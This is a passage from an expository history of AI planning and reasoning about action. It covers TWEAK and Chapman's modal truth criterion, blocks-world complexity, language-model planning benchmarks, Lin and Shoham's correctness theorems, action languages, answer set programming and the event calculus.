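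Chapman tried to copy NOAH for a project of his own. After reading Sacerdoti's description four times and writing three mistaken implementations, he had a planner that worked, but he did not know why. Sacerdoti had admitted that he developed NOAH's basic operations "in an ad hoc fashion". Chapman then wrote a simpler planner, TWEAK, that he could prove correct, and published a journal version of the work in 1987.

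TWEAK solves the Sussman anomaly as follows:

1. It adds one step for each subgoal, moving A onto B and B onto C, and leaves their order open.
2. B has to be clear before it can move, and moving A onto B would cover it. TWEAK therefore puts the move of B before the move of A.
3. A also has to be clear before it can move, and no step clears it. TWEAK adds a step that moves C to the table, and puts it before the move of A.
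4. C has to be clear before it can move, and moving B onto C would cover it. TWEAK therefore puts the move of C before the move of B.

Only one order now remains, which is the three-move plan.

### What Chapman proved

At every stage, TWEAK has to know whether a condition will be true when a step needs it, whichever order the open steps end up in. Ten steps with no fixed order have 3,628,800 possible orders, so checking each of them is impractical. Chapman found a test that avoids this, and called it the modal truth criterion. For plans without variables, it can be written as follows. Let a ≺ b mean that the plan requires a to come before b, and treat the initial state as a first step that adds the initial facts. A condition p is certain to be true just before step s if and only if

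∃t [t ≺ s ∧ Adds(t, p)] ∧ ∀c [Deletes(c, p) → s ≺ c ∨ ∃w (c ≺ w ≺ s ∧ Adds(w, p))]

where c ranges over the steps other than s. Some earlier step has to make p true. In addition, any step that makes p false has to come after s, or else another step has to make p true again in time. With ten steps, this means checking at most about a thousand combinations of t, c and w.

The criterion also shows how to repair a plan. If p might be false, the planner can find or add a step that makes it true, move the harmful step after s, or have another step restore p. Because the criterion is exact, these repairs are enough. Chapman used this to prove that any plan TWEAK returns solves the problem, and that if TWEAK reports failure or runs forever, no plan exists. He also proved that no planner for this notation can always determine whether a plan exists, although that proof used an infinite initial state.

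Chapman wrongly thought that swapping "necessarily" and "possibly" in his test for what must be true would give a test for what might be true. The original test is correct, and TWEAK depends only on it.

The proof requires very simple actions. Each action must list all its effects, and those effects cannot depend on the state in which it happens. In HACKER's blocks world, blocks had different sizes and several could sit on one block, which TWEAK could not represent. Suppose block D has space for two others, and a plan puts A, B and C on D in no fixed order. A needs space on D before it moves. Neither B nor C alone fills D, so the plan would pass the criterion, but together they leave no space for A. Indirect effects cause similar trouble, for example when carrying A into another room also moves B, which is on top of it.

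Chapman proved that if actions can have conditional or indirect effects, determining what must be true in a partially ordered plan is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. He suggested viewing the frame problem as the search for a truth criterion that a program can compute efficiently. On this view, STRIPS avoided the difficulty by restricting what its users could state about actions.

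### How hard the blocks world is

Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, proved that finding a shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, even if the goal specifies the position of every block. Bylander (1994) also credits Chenoweth with this result. Gupta and Nau showed that the difficulty does not come from achieving one subgoal undoing another, as in the Sussman anomaly, because problems of that kind are easy with the right algorithm.

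If the plan does not have to be the shortest, a simple method works whenever the goal specifies every block's position. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, is not where the goal requires. The method moves every misplaced block to the table, then builds the towers from the bottom up, so each misplaced block moves at most twice. Any plan must move each misplaced block at least once, even one already on the right support, because a block beneath it has to move. The method's plan is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest one. In the Sussman anomaly, only C has to move to the table, so the method gives the three-move plan.

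In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) traced the difficulty of finding shortest plans to what they called deadlocks. Suppose A is on X and B is on Y, and the goal is to swap A and B. Each occupies the other's destination, so one has to go on the table first, and the shortest plan takes three moves. The easy method takes four. With a single swap, it does not matter which block goes on the table. In a larger problem, one block can belong to several deadlocks, and moving it to the table can resolve them all, so the hard part is choosing which blocks to move there.

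The Sussman anomaly therefore revealed a weakness in the planners of the early 1970s rather than a difficulty in the problems they had to solve. It was still a useful test, because a general planner has no special method for blocks and has to find out that the steps should be interleaved.

The blocks world also hid some of the difficulties of planning. The easy method of clearing everything away first works because the table never fills up, every move can be undone and nothing gets used up. A robot with limited fuel cannot start that way. Chapman thought that most domains on which researchers had tried such planners were similarly forgiving. When several repairs could fix a plan, almost any would do, so nobody had needed to think much about how to choose. NOAH reconsidered hardly any of its choices and still solved many difficult problems. Some methods were openly designed for blocks, including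 Kibler and Morris's rules for discarding bad choices.

The same charge would be unfair to partial-order planning itself. Leaving the order of steps open does not depend on any fact about blocks, and Chapman's theorem covers every domain his notation can describe. The notation is a bigger problem, since Chapman himself wrote that its restrictions made TWEAK almost useless for real-world planning. Yet Fikes and Nilsson recalled in a later retrospective that research on automatic planning concentrated for many years on this simple kind of problem, often using the STRIPS representation.

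### Language models and blocks

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on blocks-world tasks and published a benchmark called PlanBench. One of their test sets had 600 problems with three to five blocks, and *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reused it. They also created Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure but disguises the names of the actions and facts. A model that relies on familiar words such as "stack" should do worse on it, while a classical planner is unaffected. Early models did badly on both versions, and in 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan but can help other programs do so.

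Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks. PlanBench's blocks-world tasks have at most 5 blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps, while theirs have up to 477 blocks and can require plans of over 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each of 45 blocks-world tasks, and a separate program checked its plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names. A revised version of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model:

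| | Solved with ordinary names, out of 45 | Solved with random names, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 29 | 29 |

With only one attempt per task, differences of a few tasks mean little, but the overall change is large. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still describes standard language models as consistently failing beyond a few blocks, but this is no longer true of the strongest models, which reason at length before answering. These models use far more computation than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds.

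The disguise has also become less effective. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recorded reasoning shows that it consistently recognized the blocks world from its structure alone, so its score may partly reflect similar tasks in its training data. But recognition cannot explain most of its success. Corrêa and colleagues also disguised four other planning domains that it never recognized, and it solved only seven fewer tasks in total in those domains than it did with ordinary names.

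In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal. This is a cruder version of the easy method because it also moves blocks that are already in place, which can make the plan more than twice as long as necessary. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so their scores do not measure whether a model can find short ones.

In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model had to make plans and carry them out in a simulated blocks world. It succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs on solvable tasks and identified all the impossible ones.

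Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured plan length. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. In their main tests, the model had to build one tower from goal blocks buried in other towers, with at most one goal block in each. The length of the shortest plan is then easy to calculate. If there are n goal blocks and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, the shortest plan has

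2 × Σ d(b) + 2(n − 1)

actions, because each move consists of picking up a block and putting it down. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with over 100 goal blocks. The classical planners stopped coping at about 25, but they had a limit of only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' tests.

Tasks of this kind contain no deadlocks, so these results are consistent with Gupta and Nau's theorem. They also exclude the Sussman anomaly, in which two of the goal blocks, A and C, start in the same tower. A further test put two goal blocks in each tower. Gemini 3 Pro still produced a valid plan for about 58% of the tasks, the same as with one goal block per tower, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21%. Even with one goal block per tower, nearly two-thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary, which is hard to reconcile with Bohnet and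 colleagues' statement that the model's successful plans stay strictly at the optimal length.

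## From collections of examples to correctness theorems

Chapman proved exactly which planning problems TWEAK handles. Researchers who built logics of action in the 1980s rarely had such a proof for their logics. They tested each logic on the shooting story and a few others, and trusted it as long as it gave the expected answers.

Sandewall called this the example-based methodology. As he described it in ETAI in November 1997, researchers treat a logic like an empirical hypothesis. They accept it until somebody finds a counterexample, and then look for another logic that handles at least that example. Chronological minimization, for example, gave the right answer about Fred, but the stolen car and the Stanford murder mystery were counterexamples to it, and later proposals had to handle all three stories.

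Lin (1991), in *A Study of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, described a "disturbing" pattern in research on the frame problem. Researchers had illustrated the problem with examples, but nobody had formally defined it. Advocates of nonmonotonic logic then claimed, again relying on sketchy examples, that it would solve the problem. Critics used the shooting story to show that this claim was false, though they could have objected that it was too vague to assess. Each repair was followed by a new counterexample, which the repair's defenders either dismissed or answered with another repair. Lin did not consider the work a waste, because the shooting problem had greatly improved understanding of the logics. But researchers still had no precise way to tell whether a theory of action was adequate.

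### Lifschitz's benchmark problems

Lifschitz presented a list of benchmark problems at a workshop in 1988. The published version contained 25 problems, each with the answer that researchers generally accepted. *The Modal Logic Z Applied to Lifschitz's Benchmark Problems* (1993), a doctoral dissertation, describes the list as a standard for judging theories of nonmonotonic reasoning and applies the logic Z to it.

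Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, reprinted eight of the problems. The third has these premises:

- Blocks A and B are heavy.
- Heavy blocks are normally on this table.
- Heavy blocks are normally red.
- A is not on this table, and B is not red.

The benchmark answer is that B is on the table and A is red, because a block that is an exception to one rule should still follow the other. As with the penguin's wings, a theory with a single abnormality predicate for both rules fails this test. Another problem on the list generalizes the Nixon diamond, and its benchmark answer is that nothing follows about Republican Quakers.

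A shared list of benchmark problems makes it harder for researchers to choose only examples that favour their own logics. But the benchmark answers came from researchers' own judgment. Elio and Pelletier pointed out that researchers justified default reasoning by citing how well ordinary people cope with the world, yet nobody had checked how ordinary people reason with defaults.

They gave 80 psychology students everyday versions of the first four problems. In one version, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, one of two drills is on the workbench, and the question is where the other one is. Only 58.5% of the answers matched the benchmark. Another 17.6% were "can't tell", and 10% put the second object with the exception. The share of answers matching the benchmark was 76% when the story gave little detail about the exception and didn't mention similarities between the two objects.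 It fell to 45% when the story gave the exception's exact location and listed similarities. In a pilot study, half the participants gave a definite answer about Republican Quakers, and these answers split evenly between hawks and pacifists.

These results do not show that the benchmark answers are wrong. The students could use what they knew about drills and workbenches, whereas the original problems were meant to exclude such knowledge. None of the problems tested was about actions, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many people would expect Fred to die.

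### Two cars and one potato

Sandewall's main objection to the example-based method was that it can never establish that a logic is right. In January 1998, he reminded Wolfgang Bibel in ETAI that computer scientists had long accepted the same point about programs, which are not proved correct just because nobody knows of an input that makes them fail.

Bibel had illustrated a solution to the qualification problem with McCarthy's potato in the tailpipe. A simple treatment is to conclude that a car starts unless we know that its tailpipe is blocked. This gives the right answer when there is one car, whether or not we know about a potato.

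Sandewall changed the story slightly. There are two cars, A and B, and somebody has put a potato into the tailpipe of one of them, but we do not know which. Since we do not know that B's tailpipe is blocked, the simple rule implies that B will start. It implies the same about A, but the car with the potato will not start. The right answer is that we cannot tell whether B will start. In another variant, there is one car, and we do not know whether the potato went in before or after somebody tried to start it.

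Circumscribing "blocked" gives the right result for the two cars. There are two minimal models, one with the potato in A and one with the potato in B, so the theory leaves open whether B starts. A test with only one car does not distinguish this method from the one that fails. Sandewall therefore asked Bibel when his method was known to work and when it was not. Bibel replied that his paper was a survey that deliberately emphasized work related to his own. Thielscher, whose work Bibel had praised, later added details about which cases his approach handles.

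A counterexample can also make a method seem worse than it is. The method may fail on one story but still be right for a large class of others, and researchers who discard it after the first failure never find out which ones.

### Intuitions and robots

The exchange with Bibel was part of a longer debate that began at a workshop in 1997. According to *Research Area of Reasoning about Actions and Change*, the panel there asked "what constitutes a good theory in this area?" Sandewall answered that researchers should stop searching for the one right logic. He proposed taking a few plausible ones and working out the range of applicability of each, meaning the class of problems for which it gives correct conclusions.

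Hayes asked what the conclusions would be correct about. He argued that no science supplies an objective account of actions and states, so people's intuitions about them are the only ultimate test of a formalism. He compared the field to linguistics, where a theory of grammar has to fit people's judgments about which sentences are grammatical. He called this the cognitive approach and contrasted it with a behavioural one, which judges a formalism by whether it helps a robot behave successfully. Hayes counted himself, Sandewall and Gelfond as taking the cognitive approach, and Reiter, Shanahan and Soutchanski as taking the behavioural one.

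Sandewall objected to his place on this list. His group used logic to model unmanned aircraft, much as an engineer would. Control engineers use the concept of a state all the time, and he thought they would be surprised to learn that intuition was their only test. He also pointed out that the choice of method was a separate matter, since a team that builds robots by revising the design after each failure is also using the example-based method. Soutchanski cautioned against making psychology the field's only foundation, because in some experiments people's ability to solve problems about everyday physics or to draw conclusions from premises depended on their culture and education.

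A robot does provide evidence independent of intuition. But its success also depends on its sensors, its program and the room it works in, and if it never faces a case like the two cars, we learn nothing from it about such cases. Without an account of which situations the robot can handle, a successful demonstration shows only that it handled one more example.

### Morgenstern's criticism

In 1996 Morgenstern, who had worked on the frame problem herself, made the broader complaint that nearly all research on it was "fundamentally flawed."

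A year later she asked why industry made so little use of nonmonotonic reasoning. She mainly blamed researchers for concentrating on difficult toy problems instead of useful problems they could solve. She also thought they paid too little attention to technique and to whether a computer could do the reasoning in a reasonable time. Her counterexample was BenInq, an expert system for medical insurance that she built with Moninder Singh. It extends the inheritance networks used for Clyde the elephant by attaching business rules to the classes, so that a class can inherit rules as well as properties. Customer service staff used it to answer questions about patients' coverage.

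Morgenstern and Sandewall asked for different things. A proof that a logic is correct for some class of problems would satisfy Sandewall even if no company ever had such a problem and the proof did not cover computing time. BenInq is evidence that simple nonmonotonic methods can be useful, but it reasons about insurance rules, so it does not show how research on the frame problem should have proceeded.

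### What a correctness theorem states

To prove a logic correct, we need a definition of the intended models that does not depend on that logic, and a class of problems to which the proof applies. A correctness theorem then states that for every problem D in the class and every statement φ,

φ is true in all intended models of D ↔ the logic derives φ from D

The logic is sound if everything it derives is true in all the intended models, and complete if it derives everything that is true in all of them.

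For the shooting story, a table can define the intended models. This one follows from the axioms in Lin's version, where a shot does not empty the gun:

| State before | After Load | After Wait | After Shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| alive, unloaded | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded |
| alive, loaded | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded |
| dead, unloaded | dead, loaded | dead, unloaded | dead, unloaded |
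| dead, loaded | dead, loaded | dead, loaded | dead, loaded |

To find the intended course of events, we choose a starting state and look up each action in turn. If Fred is alive and the gun is unloaded, loading leads to "alive, loaded", waiting leaves that state unchanged, and shooting leads to "dead, loaded". The anomalous model is not an intended one, because it requires waiting to turn "alive, loaded" into "alive, unloaded". In the 1997 debate, Geffner made the general point that rules about change are a convenient way to specify a system that moves from state to state.

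### Lin and Shoham's criterion

Lin and Shoham published this approach in 1991, and Lin's dissertation presents it in full. They first defined what it takes for a theory to describe an action completely. Choose a set of fluents, and let d be a complete description of situation s, which states for each chosen fluent whether it holds in s. A theory T in classical logic is epistemologically complete about action a if T is consistent and, for every s, every d and every chosen fluent f,

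T ∪ d ⊨ Holds(f, Result(a, s)) or T ∪ d ⊨ ¬Holds(f, Result(a, s))

where ⊨ means "implies". In other words, the theory fills in every cell of the table. The two effect axioms of the shooting story do not completely fill in a single cell. For example, they do not imply that Fred is still alive after somebody loads the gun.

Explicit frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged, make a theory long but easy to check. Lin used such a theory as the standard for judging a shorter, nonmonotonic one. He compared the two to databases of flights. One database could record, for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs among 100 cities, whether there is a flight. Another could list only the flights that exist, on the assumption that there are no others. The short database is correct if it gives the same answers as the long one.

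Lin's short theory of the shooting story consists of the two effect axioms, McCarthy's general frame axiom and the assumption that different names refer to different things. He stated that under chronological minimization, this theory has the same consequences as the long one, and that the methods of Kautz and Lifschitz would also work.

The minimization must compare only models with the same starting state. Otherwise it selects a story in which Fred is dead and the gun is loaded from the beginning, because no action then changes anything, as the last row of the table shows. Lin does not mention this restriction when discussing the shooting story, but his general theorem includes it explicitly.

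### How a refuted method can be correct

The stolen car and the Stanford murder mystery are still counterexamples to chronological minimization as a general method. Lin argued that the critics had used it incorrectly by adding an observation about the end of the story to the premises before minimizing. In Lin's approach, we minimize first and consider the observation afterwards.

In the murder mystery, the gun may or may not have been loaded at the start. Minimizing first gives one course of events for each possibility:

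- If the gun was unloaded, Fred survives the shot and the wait.
- If the gun was loaded, the shot kills him.

If we minimize first, the observation that Fred is dead then rules out the course of events in which the gun starts unloaded, so the gun was loaded. If we add the observation before minimizing, every course of events has to end with Fred dead. Fred can then die even if the gun starts unloaded, but only during an action that does not kill anyone, so the theory again allows an unexplained death.

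"Incorrect" seems too harsh a word for what the critics did. Kautz himself minimized with the observation among the premises when he described the stolen car in his own logic. Lin's result applies to a more restricted procedure than the one the counterexamples refuted.

The restriction helps less with the car. As with successor state axioms, the car's absence contradicts a theory in which only waiting took place. A contradiction is better than the conclusion that the car disappeared in the last period, but it does not explain what happened. The story contains an event that nobody recorded, and Lin left the inference of unrecorded actions to future work. In the ETAI debate, Hayes drew a related distinction between simulating the world, by deriving each state from the one before it, and drawing conclusions about the world from whatever we happen to observe. Simulation is reasonable only if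 we presume that our knowledge of the state is in some sense complete.

### How far Lin's theorems reach

Lin's general theorems allow for a state constraint as well as direct effects. To find the next state, we take everything that the direct effects and the constraint together imply, and copy all other fluents from the old state. The theorems mainly require that a complete description of a situation determine whether the constraint and the preconditions of each effect are true, and that the computed next state always be consistent and satisfy the constraint. Under these conditions, adding suitable frame axioms makes the theory epistemologically complete. The same consequences then follow without the frame axioms if we use a version of circumscription that holds the current situation fixed and minimizes the changes in the next one.

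The class includes the shooting story with the constraint that Fred is alive exactly when he is not dead. Lin wrote that it also includes most of the blocks-world examples in the literature. But it excludes the suitcase with two latches. When latch 1 is already up and somebody lifts latch 2, the direct effect and the constraint do not imply that the suitcase opens, because they do not imply that latch 1 stays up. We therefore copy "latch 1 is up" and "the suitcase is closed" from the old state, and the result violates the constraint.

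Lin's theorems show that the short theory has the right consequences. He did not claim that it solves the frame problem, even for the shooting story, because nobody had a formal criterion for when a theory is short enough, and he left that judgment to the reader.

### Results for other classes

In *Features and Fluents* (1994), Sandewall carried out the programme he had recommended in the newsletters. He defined the intended models separately from any logic, sorted problems into classes according to features such as whether the outcomes of actions are certain, and determined for which classes each method gives exactly the intended conclusions. One of the methods was PMON, the logic that states which fluents an action may change. Sandewall proved it correct for a class that allows uncertain outcomes and incomplete information about any moment in the story, but excludes indirect effects and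 simultaneous actions. His colleagues later extended PMON to indirect effects. Their report *PMON+ Fluent Logic* still includes benchmark examples for comparing the extended logic with others, though they warn that the set is not complete.

Lifschitz, who had compiled the benchmark list, was moving in the same direction. He published *Toward a Metatheory of Action* in 1991, and in 1993 he and Gelfond introduced A, a small language for describing actions and their effects. Each description in A defines its own intended models. A model consists of a starting state and a function that gives the next state for every action. The language could therefore serve as a common standard for logics that look very different.

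In *Soundness and Completeness Theorems for Three Formalizations of Action*, Kartha (1993) translated descriptions in the language A into the formalisms of Pednault, Reiter and Baker, and proved the translations sound and complete. Pednault and Reiter worked in classical logic, while Baker used circumscription with a variable Result function. The theorems show that all three formalisms yield the same answer to any question that can be expressed in A. A covers a narrow class of problems, in which actions happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and have no indirect effects. Kartha's counterexamples to Baker's method, published the following year, involve uncertain outcomes, so they do not contradict the theorem about it.

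Researchers could then widen the classes step by step. Lin and Shoham (1992) applied their criterion to simultaneous actions. Boutilier and Friedman, in *Nondeterministic Actions and the Frame Problem*, showed that their method for uncertain outcomes is equivalent to Reiter's when outcomes are certain. They could not apply Reiter's idea to each fluent separately, because the effects of an uncertain action can be correlated. For example, a method that treated Heads and Tails independently would allow a coin to land with both true or both false.

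### What the theorems leave to judgment

A theory can be epistemologically complete and still be absurd. If we change the table so that waiting always unloads the gun, and write axioms to match, the theory fills in every cell and satisfies Lin's definition. We reject it because we do not believe guns behave this way. Hayes was therefore right that somebody's intuitions still determine which models are intended.

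But the theorem greatly reduces what we have to judge by intuition. A person can check each of the table's 12 cells, but not a logic's conclusions about all 59,049 ten-step sequences that three actions allow. Once we accept the table, a correctness theorem covers all these sequences, including stories nobody has thought of.

Hayes later argued in ENRAC (1998), ETAI's companion news journal, that we have intuitions about physical worlds but none about formal models, so we also need to know how the models correspond to the world. He questioned why inertia should have a special place in the definition of the intended models. Inertia fails for drying paint, leaky containers and anything else that changes by itself. He found other assumptions equally plausible, such as that an event makes no significant difference to things far away. A proof that a logic respects inertia is therefore little help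 to someone modelling a leaky bucket, unless the class of problems also includes changes that nobody brings about.

Even the term "situation" has more than one definition to choose from. McCarthy and Hayes had defined a situation as a complete state of the universe. In his statement for the *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, Reiter insisted that it is a finite sequence of actions, not a state. On his definition, waiting once and waiting twice lead to different situations even if they leave the world in the same state. The choice of definition can affect the results, as the reviewer of Hanks and McDermott's article had noticed.

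The proofs also cover the easier problems first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full solution to the frame problem must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Kartha's class excludes all four, and Lin's 1991 class includes only some indirect effects. The language A also cannot directly express that there is a potato in one tailpipe or the other, as in Sandewall's two-car puzzle, because each of its statements about the starting state concerns a single fluent.

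## Action languages, answer set programming and the event calculus

Some repairs excluded the anomalous model by allowing inference only from cause to effect, and others by stating causes explicitly. Researchers still use methods that do one or both. Action languages state what each action causes. Answer set programming uses rules that lead only from conditions to conclusions. The event calculus combines such rules with statements about which events start and end a fluent.

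### Action languages

Gelfond and Lifschitz's language A, the one Kartha used to compare three formalisms, describes actions with a single kind of statement:

a causes L if F

Here a is an action, L is a literal (a fluent or its negation), and F is a list of literals that must be true beforehand. If there are no conditions, the author leaves out "if F". For a gun that a shot empties, the shooting story needs three statements:

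Load causes Loaded

Shoot causes ¬Loaded

Shoot causes ¬Alive if Loaded

None of them mentions waiting or inertia. Inertia is part of the definition of what a description means. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Action Languages*, define that meaning as a transition system, a graph in which the points are states and each arrow carries the name of an action. Let E(a, s) contain every L for which the description has a statement "a causes L if F" and F is true in s. If we write a state as the set of literals true in it, an arrow for action a leads from s to s′ exactly when

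E(a, s) ⊆ s′ ⊆ E(a, s) ∪ s

The first half requires the direct effects to hold in s′. The second requires every other literal in s′ to have been true already in s.

Waiting has no direct effects, so s′ can contain only literals from s. Since s′ must contain a literal for each of the two fluents, it is the same state as s. The anomalous model would need an arrow for Wait from {Alive, Loaded} to {Alive, ¬Loaded}, but ¬Loaded is neither an effect of waiting nor in the first state. A shot in {Alive, Loaded} has the effects ¬Alive and ¬Loaded, so its only arrow leads to {¬Alive, ¬Loaded}.

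The graph has four states and three actions, which makes 12 arrows, and we answer questions by following them. Suppose we know only "now Alive", which is true in two states, one with the gun loaded and one with it unloaded. From either state, the path Load, Wait, Shoot ends with Fred dead, so the query "necessarily ¬Alive after Load, Wait, Shoot" follows.

The 1993 version of A also allowed observations of the form "F after a". Gelfond and Lifschitz later regretted glossing over an ambiguity in this form. "Fred is dead after Shoot" might mean that somebody shot him and he died, or that he would die if somebody shot him now. On the first reading, a second observation about a different action contradicts it, because only one action can have come first. On the second reading, it is unclear what the observation would mean for an action with an uncertain outcome, such as a coin toss.

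They therefore separated the language for describing actions from several languages for observations and queries. One of these can also express what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In their example, latch 1 of the spring-loaded suitcase is down, somebody flips both latches at once, and the suitcase is closed afterwards. Latch 2 must have been up at the start, since otherwise both latches would now be up and the suitcase would be open. It also follows that flipping latch 1 alone would have opened the suitcase.

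The suitcase needs a richer language than A, because its opening is an indirect effect. Language B adds laws that connect fluents within a state, and finds the next state by McCain and Turner's fixed-point condition. Language C goes further and makes inertia optional. The author declares which fluents are "inertial", and can give others a different default. A paper cup with a hole in it, for example, is empty unless somebody has just filled it:

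default Empty if Hole

This partly answers Hayes's complaint that inertia deserves no special status, since leaky containers do not obey it. Whoever writes the action description still has to know which containers leak. C also has statements for uncertain effects. If "Shoot may cause ¬Alive if Loaded" replaces the definite statement, two arrows for Shoot leave the state {Alive, Loaded}, one to a state where Fred is dead and one to a state where he is alive.

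### Stable models

Answer set programming is a way of solving search problems. A user describes a problem with logical rules, and a program called a solver finds the stable models of those rules, also known as answer sets. Each rule has the form

A₀ ← A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ

where each A is an atom, a simple statement such as "the gun is loaded at time 2". The word "not" stands for negation as failure, so "not B" means that the rules give no support for B.

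Whether B has support depends on what all the rules yield, including this one. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, dealt with this circle in 1988 much as Reiter had, by guessing a set of atoms M and checking it:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not B" for some B in M.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Apply what is left, starting from nothing, until it yields no new atoms.

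If the result is M, then M is a stable model. Take the single rule p ← not q. If we guess {p}, the rule becomes the fact p, which yields {p}, so the guess is stable. If we guess {q}, step 1 deletes the rule and nothing yields q, so the guess is not stable.

Circumscription instead treats the same rule as an ordinary implication, ¬q → p, which is equivalent to "p or q" and has two minimal models, {p} and {q}. Like the anomalous model, {q} contains something that no rule supports. The two methods are still closely related. In *A New Perspective on Stable Models*, Ferraris, Lee and Lifschitz defined a stable model with a second-order formula that differs from the circumscription formula only in an extra clause for implications. Because of that clause, the truth of "not q" depends on the original set of atoms, not on the smaller set being compared with it.

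### The shooting story as a program

The program uses numbered times instead of situations. It needs two kinds of negation, since ¬Holds(f, t) means that f is false at time t, while "not" means only that support is missing. For the purposes of the definition, ¬Holds(f, t) counts as an atom of its own, and no acceptable set contains both it and Holds(f, t). The story and the effects are

Holds(Alive, 0)

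¬Holds(Loaded, 0)

Occurs(Load, 0)

Occurs(Wait, 1)

Occurs(Shoot, 2)

Holds(Loaded, t + 1) ← Occurs(Load, t)

¬Holds(Loaded, t + 1) ← Occurs(Shoot, t)

¬Holds(Alive, t + 1) ← Occurs(Shoot, t), Holds(Loaded, t)

Two more rules express inertia, in the form given by Gelfond (2010), in *Personal Perspective on the Development of Logic Programming Based KR Languages*:

Holds(f, t + 1) ← Holds(f, t), not ¬Holds(f, t + 1)

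¬Holds(f, t + 1) ← ¬Holds(f, t), not Holds(f, t + 1)

Two rules keep a fluent's truth value the same unless the program supports the opposite value. Without them, the program would not even imply that Fred is alive at time 1.

Suppose we guess the anomalous outcome, in which the gun is unloaded at time 2 and Fred is alive at time 3. The guess contains ¬Holds(Loaded, 2), so step 1 deletes the inertia rule that would have kept the gun loaded. The other inertia rule survives without its "not" condition:

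¬Holds(Loaded, 2) ← ¬Holds(Loaded, 1)

But the gun is loaded at time 1, so this rule does not apply. The rule about shots cannot help either, because it derives a death from a loaded gun and cannot be used in reverse to infer from survival that the gun was unloaded. No rule derives ¬Holds(Loaded, 2), so the guess fails.

Induction on time rules out every other guess. The program fixes the values of both fluents at time 0. Suppose it has fixed a fluent's value at time t. If an effect rule gives the fluent a value at t + 1, that value blocks inertia for the opposite one. If no effect rule applies, only the inertia rule that preserves the old value has its first condition satisfied, and it applies because nothing supports the opposite value. Either way, the fluent has exactly one possible value at t + 1. The program therefore has a single stable model, in which Fred is alive at times 0, 1 and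 2 and dead at time 3.

### From one answer to many

Some programs have several stable models. For example, the program with the rules p ← not q and q ← not p has two, {p} and {q}. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz considered such programs outside the scope of their definition, since they wanted one correct set of answers for each program. In answer set programming, every stable model counts as a solution. This avoids the old dispute between sceptical and credulous reasoners, because someone who wants a timetable, for example, needs only one that works.

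In planning, each stable model is a plan. We can remove the facts about which actions occur and let the program choose at most one action at each time. We then add a constraint, a rule without a conclusion that rejects any set satisfying its conditions. If the constraint requires Fred to be dead by time 2 and the gun starts unloaded, the only stable model has loading at time 0 and shooting at time 1.

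Constraints can also express observations, which brings back Morris's complaint about surprises. If we require Fred to be alive at time 3 in the original story, the program has no stable model. Marcello Balduccini and Gelfond addressed such cases in 2003 with CR-Prolog, which adds rules that a reasoner may use only if the regular ones give no consistent set of beliefs. For the shooting story, such a rule could state that a loaded gun may come unloaded during a wait. The reasoner concludes that Fred dies without using this rule, unless it learns that he survived, in which case it uses the rule to explain why. A similar rule about parked cars would allow the stolen car to disappear in any of the three periods, without favouring the last, though somebody still has to think of the possible accidents in advance.

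Solvers made all of this practical. According to *Origins of Answer-Set Programming* (Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2011), most solvers work in two steps. They first replace the variables with particular objects and times, then search for stable models of the resulting program. The search uses techniques from satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a large formula of simple true-or-false statements true. One such technique is to record the cause of each dead end so that the search does not repeat it. These techniques worked so well that clasp, an answer set solver, won a track of the 2009 competition for satisfiability solvers.

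### The event calculus and Golog

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published the event calculus in 1986. It describes a single timeline of events, where the situation calculus has branches for actions that nobody may ever perform. Initiates(e, f, t) means that event e makes fluent f true if it happens at time t, and Terminates(e, f, t) means that it makes f false. In a simplified version that Shanahan and others later used, the central rules are

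HoldsAt(f, t) ← Happens(e, t₁), Initiates(e, f, t₁), t₁ < t, not Clipped(t₁, f, t)

Clipped(t₁, f, t) ← Happens(e, t₂), Terminates(e, f, t₂), t₁ < t₂, t₂ < t

A fluent holds if an earlier event initiated it and no event since then has terminated ("clipped") it. A similar rule covers fluents that hold from the start.

IBM (2005) published the shooting story in this notation as an example file for reasoning software, based on a version in Shanahan's 1997 book. The uneventful middle step is a sneeze:

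Initiates(Load, Loaded, t)

Terminates(Shoot, Loaded, t)

Terminates(Shoot, Alive, t) ← HoldsAt(Loaded, t)

Happens(Load, 0)

Happens(Sneeze, 1)

Happens(Shoot, 2)

Loading initiates Loaded at time 0. The sneeze is the only event between the loading and time 2, and it terminates nothing, so the gun is still loaded at time 2. The shot therefore terminates Alive, and the rule no longer implies that Fred is alive at time 3.

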